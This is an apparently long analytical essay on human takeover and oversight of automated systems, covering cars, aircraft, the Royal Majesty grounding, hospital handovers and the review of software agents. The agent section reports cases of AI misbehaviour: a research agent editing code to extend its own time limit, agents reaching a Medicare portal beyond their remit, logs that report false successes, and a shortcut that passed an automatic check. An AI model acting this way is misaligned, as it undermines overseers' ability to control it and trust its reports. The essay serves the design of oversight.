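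Some of the results were less worrying. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes, and the experiment had few participants. In the medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited, which is a good reason to ask for help before it is urgent.

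Aircraft manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the equipment meant to support the lone pilot, so "not demonstrated" doesn't mean that the idea can never be safe. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency believes it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead with single-pilot flights.

The Air France 447 accident shows how much such equipment would have to do. The captain was on a rest break and two other pilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected. By the time he returned, about a minute and a half later, the aircraft had already stalled.

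### Whether to need a sudden handover at all

A person at the controls can deal with problems that the designers did not foresee. Sometimes handing over control is the only option, since an aircraft that has lost its airspeed readings can't stop. But a sudden handover takes that person by surprise. It also puts them in the position Bainbridge described, doing the hardest part of the job with little recent practice.

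A car that can stop by itself changes the comparison. Let l be the share of drivers who don't respond in time, q the chance that a driver who does take over crashes, and s the chance that the car's own stop ends in a crash. If the car asks the driver first and stops by itself when there is no answer, the chance of a crash is

(1 − l)q + ls

If the car always stops by itself, the chance is s. The first chance is lower whenever q is lower than s, whatever l is, unless nobody ever responds. So for a car with a decent fallback, the important question is whether drivers who take over do better than the car would have done. A fast takeover time doesn't show that they do, because a startled driver can quickly switch off a system that was about to stop safely and then swerve into a van.

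The formula leaves out the danger while the car waits for the driver to respond, and the nuisance of cars stopping when a driver could have continued. It also treats s as fixed, although stopping in a live motorway lane in fog is much worse than stopping on a hard shoulder. Without a fallback, s is close to 1 in a dangerous situation, so response time matters a great deal because nearly every driver who responds late crashes.

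On this reasoning, a system that can reach a safe state should never depend on a sudden handover. It can still offer control to a driver who is ready, and hand over routinely, with plenty of notice, at the end of a motorway. Zhang and colleagues also argue for giving drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or warnings sent between cars, rather than trying to make them react faster. For failures that leave no time and no safe state, designers need backup sensors and controls, with the person only as a last resort.

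Automatic stopping needs working brakes and enough sensing to find a place to stop, either of which may be what has failed. A backup that shares a power supply with the main system can fail along with it, much as the pilots of Air France 447 lost the autopilot and their airspeed readings at the same time.

### What carries over to other settings

The times in seconds don't apply to remote operators. A driver's takeover time includes moving hands and feet to controls they have used for years. Someone who takes over a delivery robot from an office may have to find the right window, wait for a delayed picture and remember which way the robot is facing. This will probably take much longer than 2.72 seconds, and only a test with the actual equipment will show how much longer.

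The directions of the effects are more likely to carry over to other settings. People who have to put something down first will be slower to take over, and a first takeover will usually go worse than a second. An audible alert should work better than one in a corner of the screen. These effects don't depend much on the task being driving, although nearly all of the measurements come from drivers.

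Unlike the aircraft, the robot can usually stop and wait while its overseer looks around. If the overseer takes control at once and reverses it out of the flooded underpass, they may hit a cyclist the camera doesn't show. It would be better to keep the robot still until the overseer has looked behind it, and to record how long that takes as well as how soon they first touched the controls.

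## Handovers on ships and between people

A driver who has to take over from an automated car gets seconds of warning. A ship moves slowly enough to give its crew minutes or hours, but they can spend that time trusting a wrong position and passing it on to whoever relieves them.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to the first hour of the voyage, about 34 hours before the grounding.

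The ship found its position by GPS. The antenna cable ran loose across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. By 52 minutes after departure, it had come away from the antenna enough to interrupt the satellite signal. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate left out the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions in the same way as when they came from satellites.

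The receiver signaled the change by chirping like a wristwatch for one second, and from then on its small screen showed the letters "DR" and "SOL". The officer on watch probably didn't hear the chirp, because the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console. The installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark, because they expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellites to stop sending usable positions. The officers knew what the letters meant and plotted the receiver's positions on the chart every hour, yet they all testified that they had not seen the letters.

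On earlier voyages, the officers had learned to listen for a different warning, a loud autopilot alarm that GPS trouble usually set off. It sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver was estimating too, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The alarm could not sound, and the officers took its silence as a sign that the GPS was working.

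A drift of 17 miles in about 34 hours averages half a knot, or 200 metres every 13 minutes. The ship also carried Loran-C, an older system based on radio signals from land. When the captain had it checked after the grounding, it showed the correct position. The autopilot could use either system but could not compare them. Loran-C was less accurate near Bermuda, but at the average rate of drift, even an alarm set to sound when the two positions differed by two miles would have gone off after about four hours.

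The master made his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour. They plotted the GPS positions, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map on the radar screen. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup for the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the error by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

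The officers had several more chances on the last evening.

| Time | Signal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A buoy appeared on the radar, but glare kept the chief officer from confirming by eye which one it was | He took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, which he expected to see there. It was probably one that marked a wreck far to the west |
| 20:00 | The watch changed | He told the second officer about the traffic, course, speed and position, but not how he had identified the buoy |
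| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that ships in the lanes don't normally see | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. Nobody told the master when he visited the bridge |
| 21:45 | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track |
| Last hour | The water under the ship was less than 3 metres deep in places | Officers normally set the depth alarm to 3 metres at sea, but it was still at 0, the harbour setting |
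| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

At about 22:20 the ship veered and leaned over. The master felt it in his office and ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar, set to a range of 12 miles, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using one radar, set to 6 miles. The master ordered the rudder hard to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

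The watch changed eight times while the error was detectable. If each person taking over had made an independent check with a one-in-five chance of exposing the error, the chance of all eight missing it would have been 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In fact they all relied on the same GPS position, so eight checks were little more likely to expose the error than one.

The second officer's lie made things much worse, and the NTSB included his inaction in the probable cause. It also blamed the design of the bridge system and the owner's training. The officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had three weeks of training on the job, with no test of whether he understood the equipment. The master's question, "Have you seen the buoy?", was easy to answer with a yes. Asking "How did you identify it?" might have exposed the chief officer's guess two hours before the second officer's lie.

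### What a remote operator cannot see or feel

Some ships now have no officer on the bridge for part of their work. A remotely operated ship is run partly or wholly from a control centre elsewhere, usually on land. An autonomous ship decides some of its own actions under specified conditions. A ship can be both, and may still carry a crew for other jobs.

Almost everything that could have kept the Royal Majesty from running aground came from outside the navigation display. A remote operator sees an unexpected red light only if a camera points towards it and the picture is good enough. The operator can't feel the ship lean, as the master did, although an instrument can report the angle. Nor can the operator hear a change in the engine's note or the whistle of a buoy unless the system is designed to send the sound ashore. All of this information has to travel over a link that may delay or lose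 it.

Still, the second officer had a window and two lookouts and could feel the ship move, but he believed the map. A control centre that automatically compared two independent positions would have been safer than his bridge. The loss of motion, sound and view matters most for problems the designers did not foresee, because they are least likely to have fitted sensors for those.

### The IMO code

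The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for remotely operated and autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It applies to cargo ships, so it would not cover a cruise ship such as the Royal Majesty. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Before that, a working group is due to plan a period for gathering experience with the voluntary code.

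Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), one human master remains responsible for each ship at any moment. The master may work ashore if nobody is on board, and several masters may take turns during a voyage. Remote operators should have at least the qualifications required by the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation and in the particular ship.

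The code does not lay down a takeover procedure, but its provisions imply roughly this one:

1. The ship alerts the operator, with enough information to show the likely consequences.
2. The operator finds out which ship it is, what it is doing and which location controls it.
3. The operator overrides the automatic system through a simple control that works independently of it.
4. Control passes to one location only, without a gap, and both the ship and the centre show where it now is.

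Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume responsibility. The code sets no minimum time, maximum latency or maximum number of ships per operator, and leaves the national authority to judge each arrangement. An authority that has approved a centre for one ship may need to review its assumptions if the centre adds a second.

The link should keep its capacity after any single failure, send the most important data first when capacity drops, and have its performance monitored. If the link becomes too poor, the ship may have to enter a fallback state, which its designers must define in advance and be able to test. The fallback should not create an intolerable risk, and some ships will need more than one independent fallback.

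This flexibility is reasonable while few such ships exist, because a limit that suits a harbour ferry would make little sense in mid-ocean. But the code says that the crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over", and nobody can promise to be prepared after hours in which nothing has happened. Under the code, companies should design watch duties that keep people attentive, but it doesn't say how.

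A more basic weakness of fallbacks is that a ship enters one only when it detects that it has left the conditions it can handle, and the Royal Majesty's autopilot detected nothing. The code partly addresses this by calling for risk assessments to consider events that affect several systems at once. An assessor who thought of the shared compass and speed readings would have found the flaw in the alarm. After the grounding, the NTSB had asked for more specific protection: several independent position receivers, automatic comparison between them, and critical alarms that continue until someone silences them.

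### More time, but more to find out

Two ships approaching each other head-on at 14 knots each, starting 6 nautical miles apart, meet in about 13 minutes. That is nearly 80 times the ten seconds that a driver gets to take over under the United Nations rules for self-driving cars.

A remote operator may need most of the available time. In an invented example, the operator takes 2 minutes to notice the alert and leave another ship in a safe condition. Learning the ship's heading, the traffic, the depth of the water and what the autopilot was going to do takes 6 minutes, and choosing a manoeuvre takes 1. The ship then needs 3 minutes to turn far enough. The total of 12 minutes leaves less than a minute to spare, so a second alert during that time could make the operator too late.

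If the ship alerted the operator at 12 miles instead of 6, the operator would have nearly 14 minutes to spare. But many encounters at that distance resolve themselves when the other ship turns, so the operator would also get more needless alerts.

The Royal Majesty's master needed no more than about five minutes to discover where he was, but he was already on board, knew the ship and the route, and had visited the bridge ten minutes before the ship veered. An operator who has just opened the display for one of several ships starts out knowing much less. Maritime research has no set of studies comparable to the 129 driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, so a shipping company can't look up how long a takeover typically takes. It has to time its own operators, with as many ships on the screen as they will supervise in practice.

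The slow pace of a ship also makes some dangers harder to notice. Crew on the bridge can't see a drift of half a knot, and someone in an office is even less likely to notice it. The Royal Majesty's crew had about 34 hours to correct their course but didn't begin to do so until the last five minutes.

### What hospitals found

Hospital doctors hand over their patients every time a shift ends, and an omission can lead to a missed test or the wrong drug. Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a remedy in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014). The programme, called I-PASS, gives doctors a fixed order for the handover:

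- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened and what the plan is.
- Action list: what remains to be done, by whom and when.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might go wrong and what to do then.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

Nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced it for their trainee doctors, together with workshops, observation of real handovers and a campaign to change habits. The study covered 10,740 admissions and compared six months before the programme with six months after it at each hospital. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, which doctors then classified without knowing which period each case came from.

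Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and cases of preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement did not come from longer conversations.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so some other change may have helped. Reassuringly, harm nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which would be surprising if patients had been healthier in the second period or the nurses less thorough. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and the study can't separate the effect of the five-part format from that of the training and the campaign around it.

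Later studies also support structured handovers, but their evidence on harm to patients is weaker. A 2018 trial led by Brodie Parent introduced a version of the programme in eight intensive care units in random order. Staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients' time in hospital and on ventilators did not change. In 2023 Starmer and colleagues reported that handover-related harm had fallen by 47% across 32 hospitals. That figure came from surveys of trainee doctors, who may report differently just after a campaign about handovers. There is good evidence that a structured handover passes on more of the important information, and fairly good evidence that it prevents harm where people also train and practise.

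### What a handover message must contain

I-PASS alone might not have prevented the grounding of the Royal Majesty. The second officer could have accurately repeated back the mistaken report that the ship had passed the entrance buoy at 19:20. Repeating a message back exposes misunderstandings between two people, but not a mistake they share. A handover for an automated system therefore has to include the source of each important belief.

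Together, the grounding and the hospital study suggest these contents:

1. How urgent the situation is, and when the next irreversible step will happen.
2. What the system is doing and what it is supposed to achieve.
3. What the outgoing person knows, how they know it and when they last checked, with the system's own reports kept apart from independent checks.
4. Anything unexplained, including things that should have happened and did not.
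5. Any alarm or setting that differs from normal.
6. What remains to be done, by whom and by when.
7. What might go wrong, what to do then, and whether the newcomer may do it without asking.
8. Who is in control now, and what ends their responsibility.

Here is an illustrative message about a program that is moving a company's files overnight:

> Ben, this is Maria, handing over the file transfer at 18:00. It needs a decision before 02:00. The program is copying 600,000 customer files to the new storage system. At about 03:00 it will finish and start deleting the originals, and we have no other copies. According to the program's log, 420,000 files have been copied with no errors, but I have not confirmed that. I opened 50 of the copies at 17:30 and one was blank, although it is logged as copied correctly. I don't know why. I switched off the low-space alarm at 14:00 during a test, and it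 is still off. Please switch it back on first, then find out why that copy is blank. If you don't have the answer and a fix by 02:00, press Pause. You don't need permission, and a pause delays the work but loses nothing. Lena in the storage team will answer her phone until midnight. I'm in charge until you have told me the plan in your own words and said that you have control.

One blank file in a sample of 50 suggests that about 8,400 of the 420,000 files already copied are blank, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 45,000. Maria was right to report the count and leave the cause open, because "mostly fine" would have hidden the size of the risk and that nobody understood it.

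If Ben answers that the transfer is going well apart from one blank file, he has overlooked the deadline, and Maria should not leave yet. Before she leaves, he should also open a few copies and compare them with the originals, since the log has already been wrong at least once.

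## Reviewing and stopping software agents

In the invented handover, the program's log showed no errors, but Maria found the blank file by opening some of the copies. Overseers of software agents often have the same problem, because most of what they know about the work comes from the agent itself.

### What the overseer sees

An agent's overseer may see any of the things in this table, and each can reveal some faults and hide others.

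| What the overseer sees | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| A request to approve one action | A plainly dangerous command | A harmless-looking command that is wrong for the task |
| A plan | A misunderstood goal or a missing step | A step that the agent later skips or carries out badly |
| A log of actions | A skipped or forbidden step | A failure that appears as a success, or anything at all if the log is too long to read |
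| A summary | A wrong conclusion, or a doubtful assumption that the agent reports | An error or assumption that the agent does not report |
| The finished work | A wrong result, if the overseer tests the right part of it | A bad method, or damage somewhere else |

Agent logs get long quickly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe five agents that worked together to find which American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

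People who do read the log may believe it when it is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The participant accepted the log's record that all three items were in the cart, but one was missing.

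Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

An agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. A less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how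 the agent had reached its answer.

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, had a quick way to check the results of a different task, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should too. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't rely on the agent's account, but the reviewer must know how flies walk.

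Checking that the code runs and the output looks plausible misses some faults. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. If the labels track leg movements, the code still runs without errors and the legs still alternate. To catch the shift, the overseer has to compare some labels with the video itself.

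Asking the agent to explain what it did is a poor substitute for these checks. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Shorter displays

One remedy for logs that are too long is to show people less. In a second study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements together with the agent's assumptions.

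People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked sensible. But a flowchart can show that the agent went to the right website without showing that it read the right line there.

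The researchers then built the checklist into the full log and compared this display with the ordinary one in a test with 12 new participants. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one.

The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers. People's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

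The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand, but they followed the agent's account of its work, so they ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly reported meeting. Participants could also look up the answers themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a warning to designers who judge a display by how quickly people use it or how confident they feel.

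The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. A parent knows whether the family lives in Washington State, which affects the aquarium's prices, and can correct that assumption without reading the log. In the first study, only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere.

### Faults that pass the tests

Programmers have an advantage over most overseers because they can run the finished work and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people used this advantage. Each participant did six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote the code. The code had to pass an automatic check before participants could submit it, and the researchers warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

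Everyone worked under three conditions, twice each:

- **No defect:** the code was correct and passed the check.
- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but passed the check.
- **Visible failure:** the code was wrong and failed the check, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result (39%). For 34 of the 43 faults they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

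They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that another five minutes would have helped, because fixing a fault itself takes time.

People most often failed at deciding what to test. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 of these their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 40 they tested a risk specific to the task. That test exposed the fault in 35 tasks, and people recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. In the remaining two of the 65, they fixed the fault by other routes.

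In one task, the agent's code added up customers' bills but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed that fault, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

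Participants with more programming skill fixed more of their silent faults. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups are small, but the trend is what one would expect if the hard part is knowing what could go wrong. Frequent users of agents did no better than infrequent users.

Participants also caught more silent faults in the second round (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36), after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They didn't check more often, but they recognised more of the faults. Practice and the discovery that the experiment contained traps may each explain some of the improvement.

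People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is the most striking result, but also the least certain. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people alert and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

The first of these groups had only 12 people and the second had six. Across all the task orders, people did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). If alertness had simply worn off, performance should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but six people are too few to show how long an overseer stays alert.

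How busy people looked was a poor guide to how well they were checking, so an employer who counted keystrokes might well reward the wrong people. When people fixed a silent fault, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not differ reliably between the two cases.

These were short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. People may check more carefully at work, where a mistake could cost their employer money, but they would also have far more code to check.

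### What approval rates show

Developers of agents have much larger data sets than these, but their data mostly record what people clicked. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later figure of 97%.

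A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that the overseer is careless. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect overseer rejects those 30 and approves 97%, but so does someone who rejects 30 requests at random and lets through about 29 of the dangerous ones. The approval rate can't distinguish between them because, in the terms of signal detection theory, it depends on how many requests are dangerous as well as on the overseer's sensitivity and threshold. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

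A test with commands known to be dangerous is much more informative. Anthropic ran one, according to Hyrax, a software vendor's blog. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. This rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, which is barely higher than the rate at which ordinary users reject commands of any kind. The two groups may differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that approval requests are a weak safeguard.

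Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block each command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline. Anthropic has made this "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team plans. The company was testing its own product, and the catch rate doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. Even so, the false alarm rate would have to be very high to make the testers' 13.6% preferable.

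Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. This is plausible, but people also reject harmless plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the rejection rates for plans and single requests don't measure the same thing.

Many users stop approving individual actions. According to a Blockchain News report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by the time they have used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

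The rise in automatic approval could mean that people have learned what the agent does well, or that they have become careless. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also points out that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may have changed it to suit themselves once they knew the product. People who come back 750 times are also unlikely to be typical of those who start.

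More frequent interruptions by experienced users do not prove that they are more vigilant. Users who have switched off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to object, whereas before they could object when each request appeared. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have moved from being a gate to being a switch, so the agent carries on if they look away.

### Whether agents weaken their overseers

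Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents wears away the attention, judgement and knowledge of the work that oversight needs. This is a stronger claim than that people get tired of clicking.

Some of this rests on research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People have also reported struggling to stay engaged, and there is early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings suggest that people think less about work while a machine is doing it.

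Mitchell and colleagues infer that a person who has overseen agents for a year will catch fewer faults than they did at the start. They base this mainly on Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators and other research on automation, and describe the evidence about agents as emerging. They also describe a possible feedback loop, which they do not claim to have observed, in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired overseers and the agents become better at winning approval.

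It is reasonable to infer that relying on agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Airline pilots who relied on automation had more trouble with the thinking parts of flying than with the manual parts, and overseeing an agent is almost entirely thinking. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were getting rusty. But the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened within a session, so it may be fatigue that goes away overnight. Frequent users in *Looks Fine to Me* did no worse than the others, which is evidence against a rapid loss of skill, but not conclusive because they may have been better programmers to begin with. Settling the question would take a study that tested the same people on comparable faults at the beginning and end of a year.

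Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did better after they had seen their mistakes, though adapting will be harder for overseers who never find out what they missed.

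Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This reduces output somewhat, but it is sensible even if the loss of skill turns out to be small, because the best programmers in the experiment were also the best at catching faults.

### Fewer and more consequential reviews

People who can't review everything should review what matters most. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval and saving approval requests for consequential actions. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, and the agent can finish a whole unit of work before a person reviews it.

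Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who leaves three or four sessions running and checks on them when he needs to. But when the agent reviews proposed code changes for him and the result will affect other teams, he goes back to reviewing each change himself. This is a company's account of its own product, so it illustrates how someone divides his attention but doesn't establish whether doing so is safe.

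Fewer reviews give the overseer more time for each one. An hour allows 15 seconds each for 240 requests, or six minutes each for ten. But asking less often won't be enough, because the testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the beginning of a session, when they had answered few requests. The remaining requests also have to include enough evidence for the overseer to judge them.

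If the agent decides which actions are consequential, it may misjudge an action it has misunderstood, so it is safer to set rules by type of action and enforce them outside the agent. For instance, the agent might need approval to delete something permanently, spend money, send a message outside the company or change its own permissions. Repeated problems are another good reason to involve a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

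Such rules would not have caught the billing program that ignored refunds, because the agent made that mistake in a routine edit that no sensible list would include. Silent faults of this kind start to matter later, when the program begins billing customers, so a reviewer should test a refund at that point. In the biology laboratory, the time to check would be when the researchers are about to rely on the result.

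Overseers can prevent some faults by giving fuller instructions at the start, but this has drawbacks too. In a small test at the laboratory, an agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, while detailed ones made it more expensive to run. Passi and Singh add that spelling out every important detail would defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

### Stopping an agent

Reviewing an agent's work is of little use if nobody can stop it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a scientific research agent whose experiments had a time limit. When some of them ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent can bypass a limit that it can edit, so the control that stops it has to be kept where it cannot make changes.

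An agent can also do damage faster than its overseer can stop it. If it deletes 40 files a second and the overseer takes ten seconds to notice and press Stop, 400 files will be gone. Actions this fast need approval beforehand or a backup.

Stopping an agent's main program may also leave other work running. The agent may have started other programs, scheduled a job for midnight or passed part of its work to another agent, and its passwords will still work. Passi and Singh say organisations should decide in advance who can halt an agent and who can cancel its access. A company can test its stop command by using it during a harmless task and watching for an hour to see whether anything else changes.

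People can stop an agent only if they know it is doing something that should be stopped. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August, one to three months later, and notified the government in September. Even a perfect stop button would not have shortened the delay in discovery.

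Regular reviews of what agents have accessed can shorten it. If somebody reviews the records every T days, and each review has the same independent chance c of catching a problem, the average delay before they catch it is

T × (1/c − 1/2)

A careful weekly review that catches 80% of problems does so an average of about five days after they arise, while a hurried daily review that catches 20% takes four and a half days. If the weekly review caught only 13.6% of problems, the share of dangerous commands that the testers caught, the average delay would be about 48 days.

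The formula overstates how well the hurried daily review works, because it assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a problem. A reviewer who passes over an entry because they don't know that the agent should not have visited that website will probably pass over it again the next day.

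## Testing whether the overseer and the arrangement work

An organisation can use the formula for the average delay only if it knows c, the chance that its reviewer catches a problem. Few have measured c. Most judge an overseer by a certificate, by how confident the person seems, or by their general skill at the work.

An employer who wants to know how often an overseer catches dangerous faults has to present some and count how many the overseer finds. A certificate shows only that somebody once passed an exam or attended a course. Confidence is a poor guide, since people in the coding experiment were confident about most of the faulty programs they submitted. General skill is a better guide, but even the advanced programmers in that experiment left more than two-fifths of the silent faults unfixed.

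### What a driving licence establishes

In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). About half of the assistants work there, and those assistants hold Philippine driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that people who influence cars on American roads should generally have passed an American driving test, because the rules differ between countries. It found no other company with a policy like Waymo's. Motional exempts only a few assistants from its licence requirement, because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

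Waymo replies that its assistants never drive. It adds in its letter to Markey that the staff abroad learn the local road rules, and that every assistant must pass a separate certification test for each type of request before answering live ones.

A driving licence shows that its holder once knew the rules and could control a car with an examiner present. It also comes with a driving record, which is the part Aurora values most. Interiano explains that requiring a US licence lets the company check applicants' records and exclude people with serious offences. Waymo also checks driving records.

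No driving test checks whether someone can understand a street within seconds from camera pictures, without having seen the approach to it, as a remote assistant must. Motional's exception therefore makes sense, since somebody who can't work the pedals may still judge a street scene well. Even an American licence is an imperfect match for the rules where the car is driving, because an assistant in Michigan may advise a car in California.

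Markey's office asks whether the assistant in the school-bus incident had a US licence. An assistant with one would be more likely to know the rule about stopping for school buses, but would find the bus's stop sign no easier to see on a screen. Waymo would benefit more from knowing whether the assistant didn't know the rule or couldn't see the sign than from knowing who issued the licence.

California legislators have argued about the same point. A bill that the state Senate passed by 27 votes to 9 would require remote assistants to work in the United States and hold a California licence. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis, *SB 1246* (2026), recommended dropping the licence requirement for assistants, partly because they don't perform the driving task, and requiring a US licence only for remote drivers and for technicians who go out to the cars. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about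 Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman disputes the claim that assistants don't drive, arguing that giving a car "one additional input" can make someone a driver.

His argument matters for who is legally a driver, but somebody who tells a car whether a school bus is loading children needs to know about school buses, whatever the law calls them. A knowledge test on American road rules is a reasonable minimum, and people can sit one in Manila. Markey's office is right that a Philippine licence doesn't replace it, but a US licence wouldn't show that the holder is good at remote assistance either.

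Waymo's own programme comes closer. Trainees practise on playbacks of real events. The company scores assistants on correctness and handling time, withdraws certification at once after a mistake, and makes everyone recertify every six months. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme against the industry's best practice.

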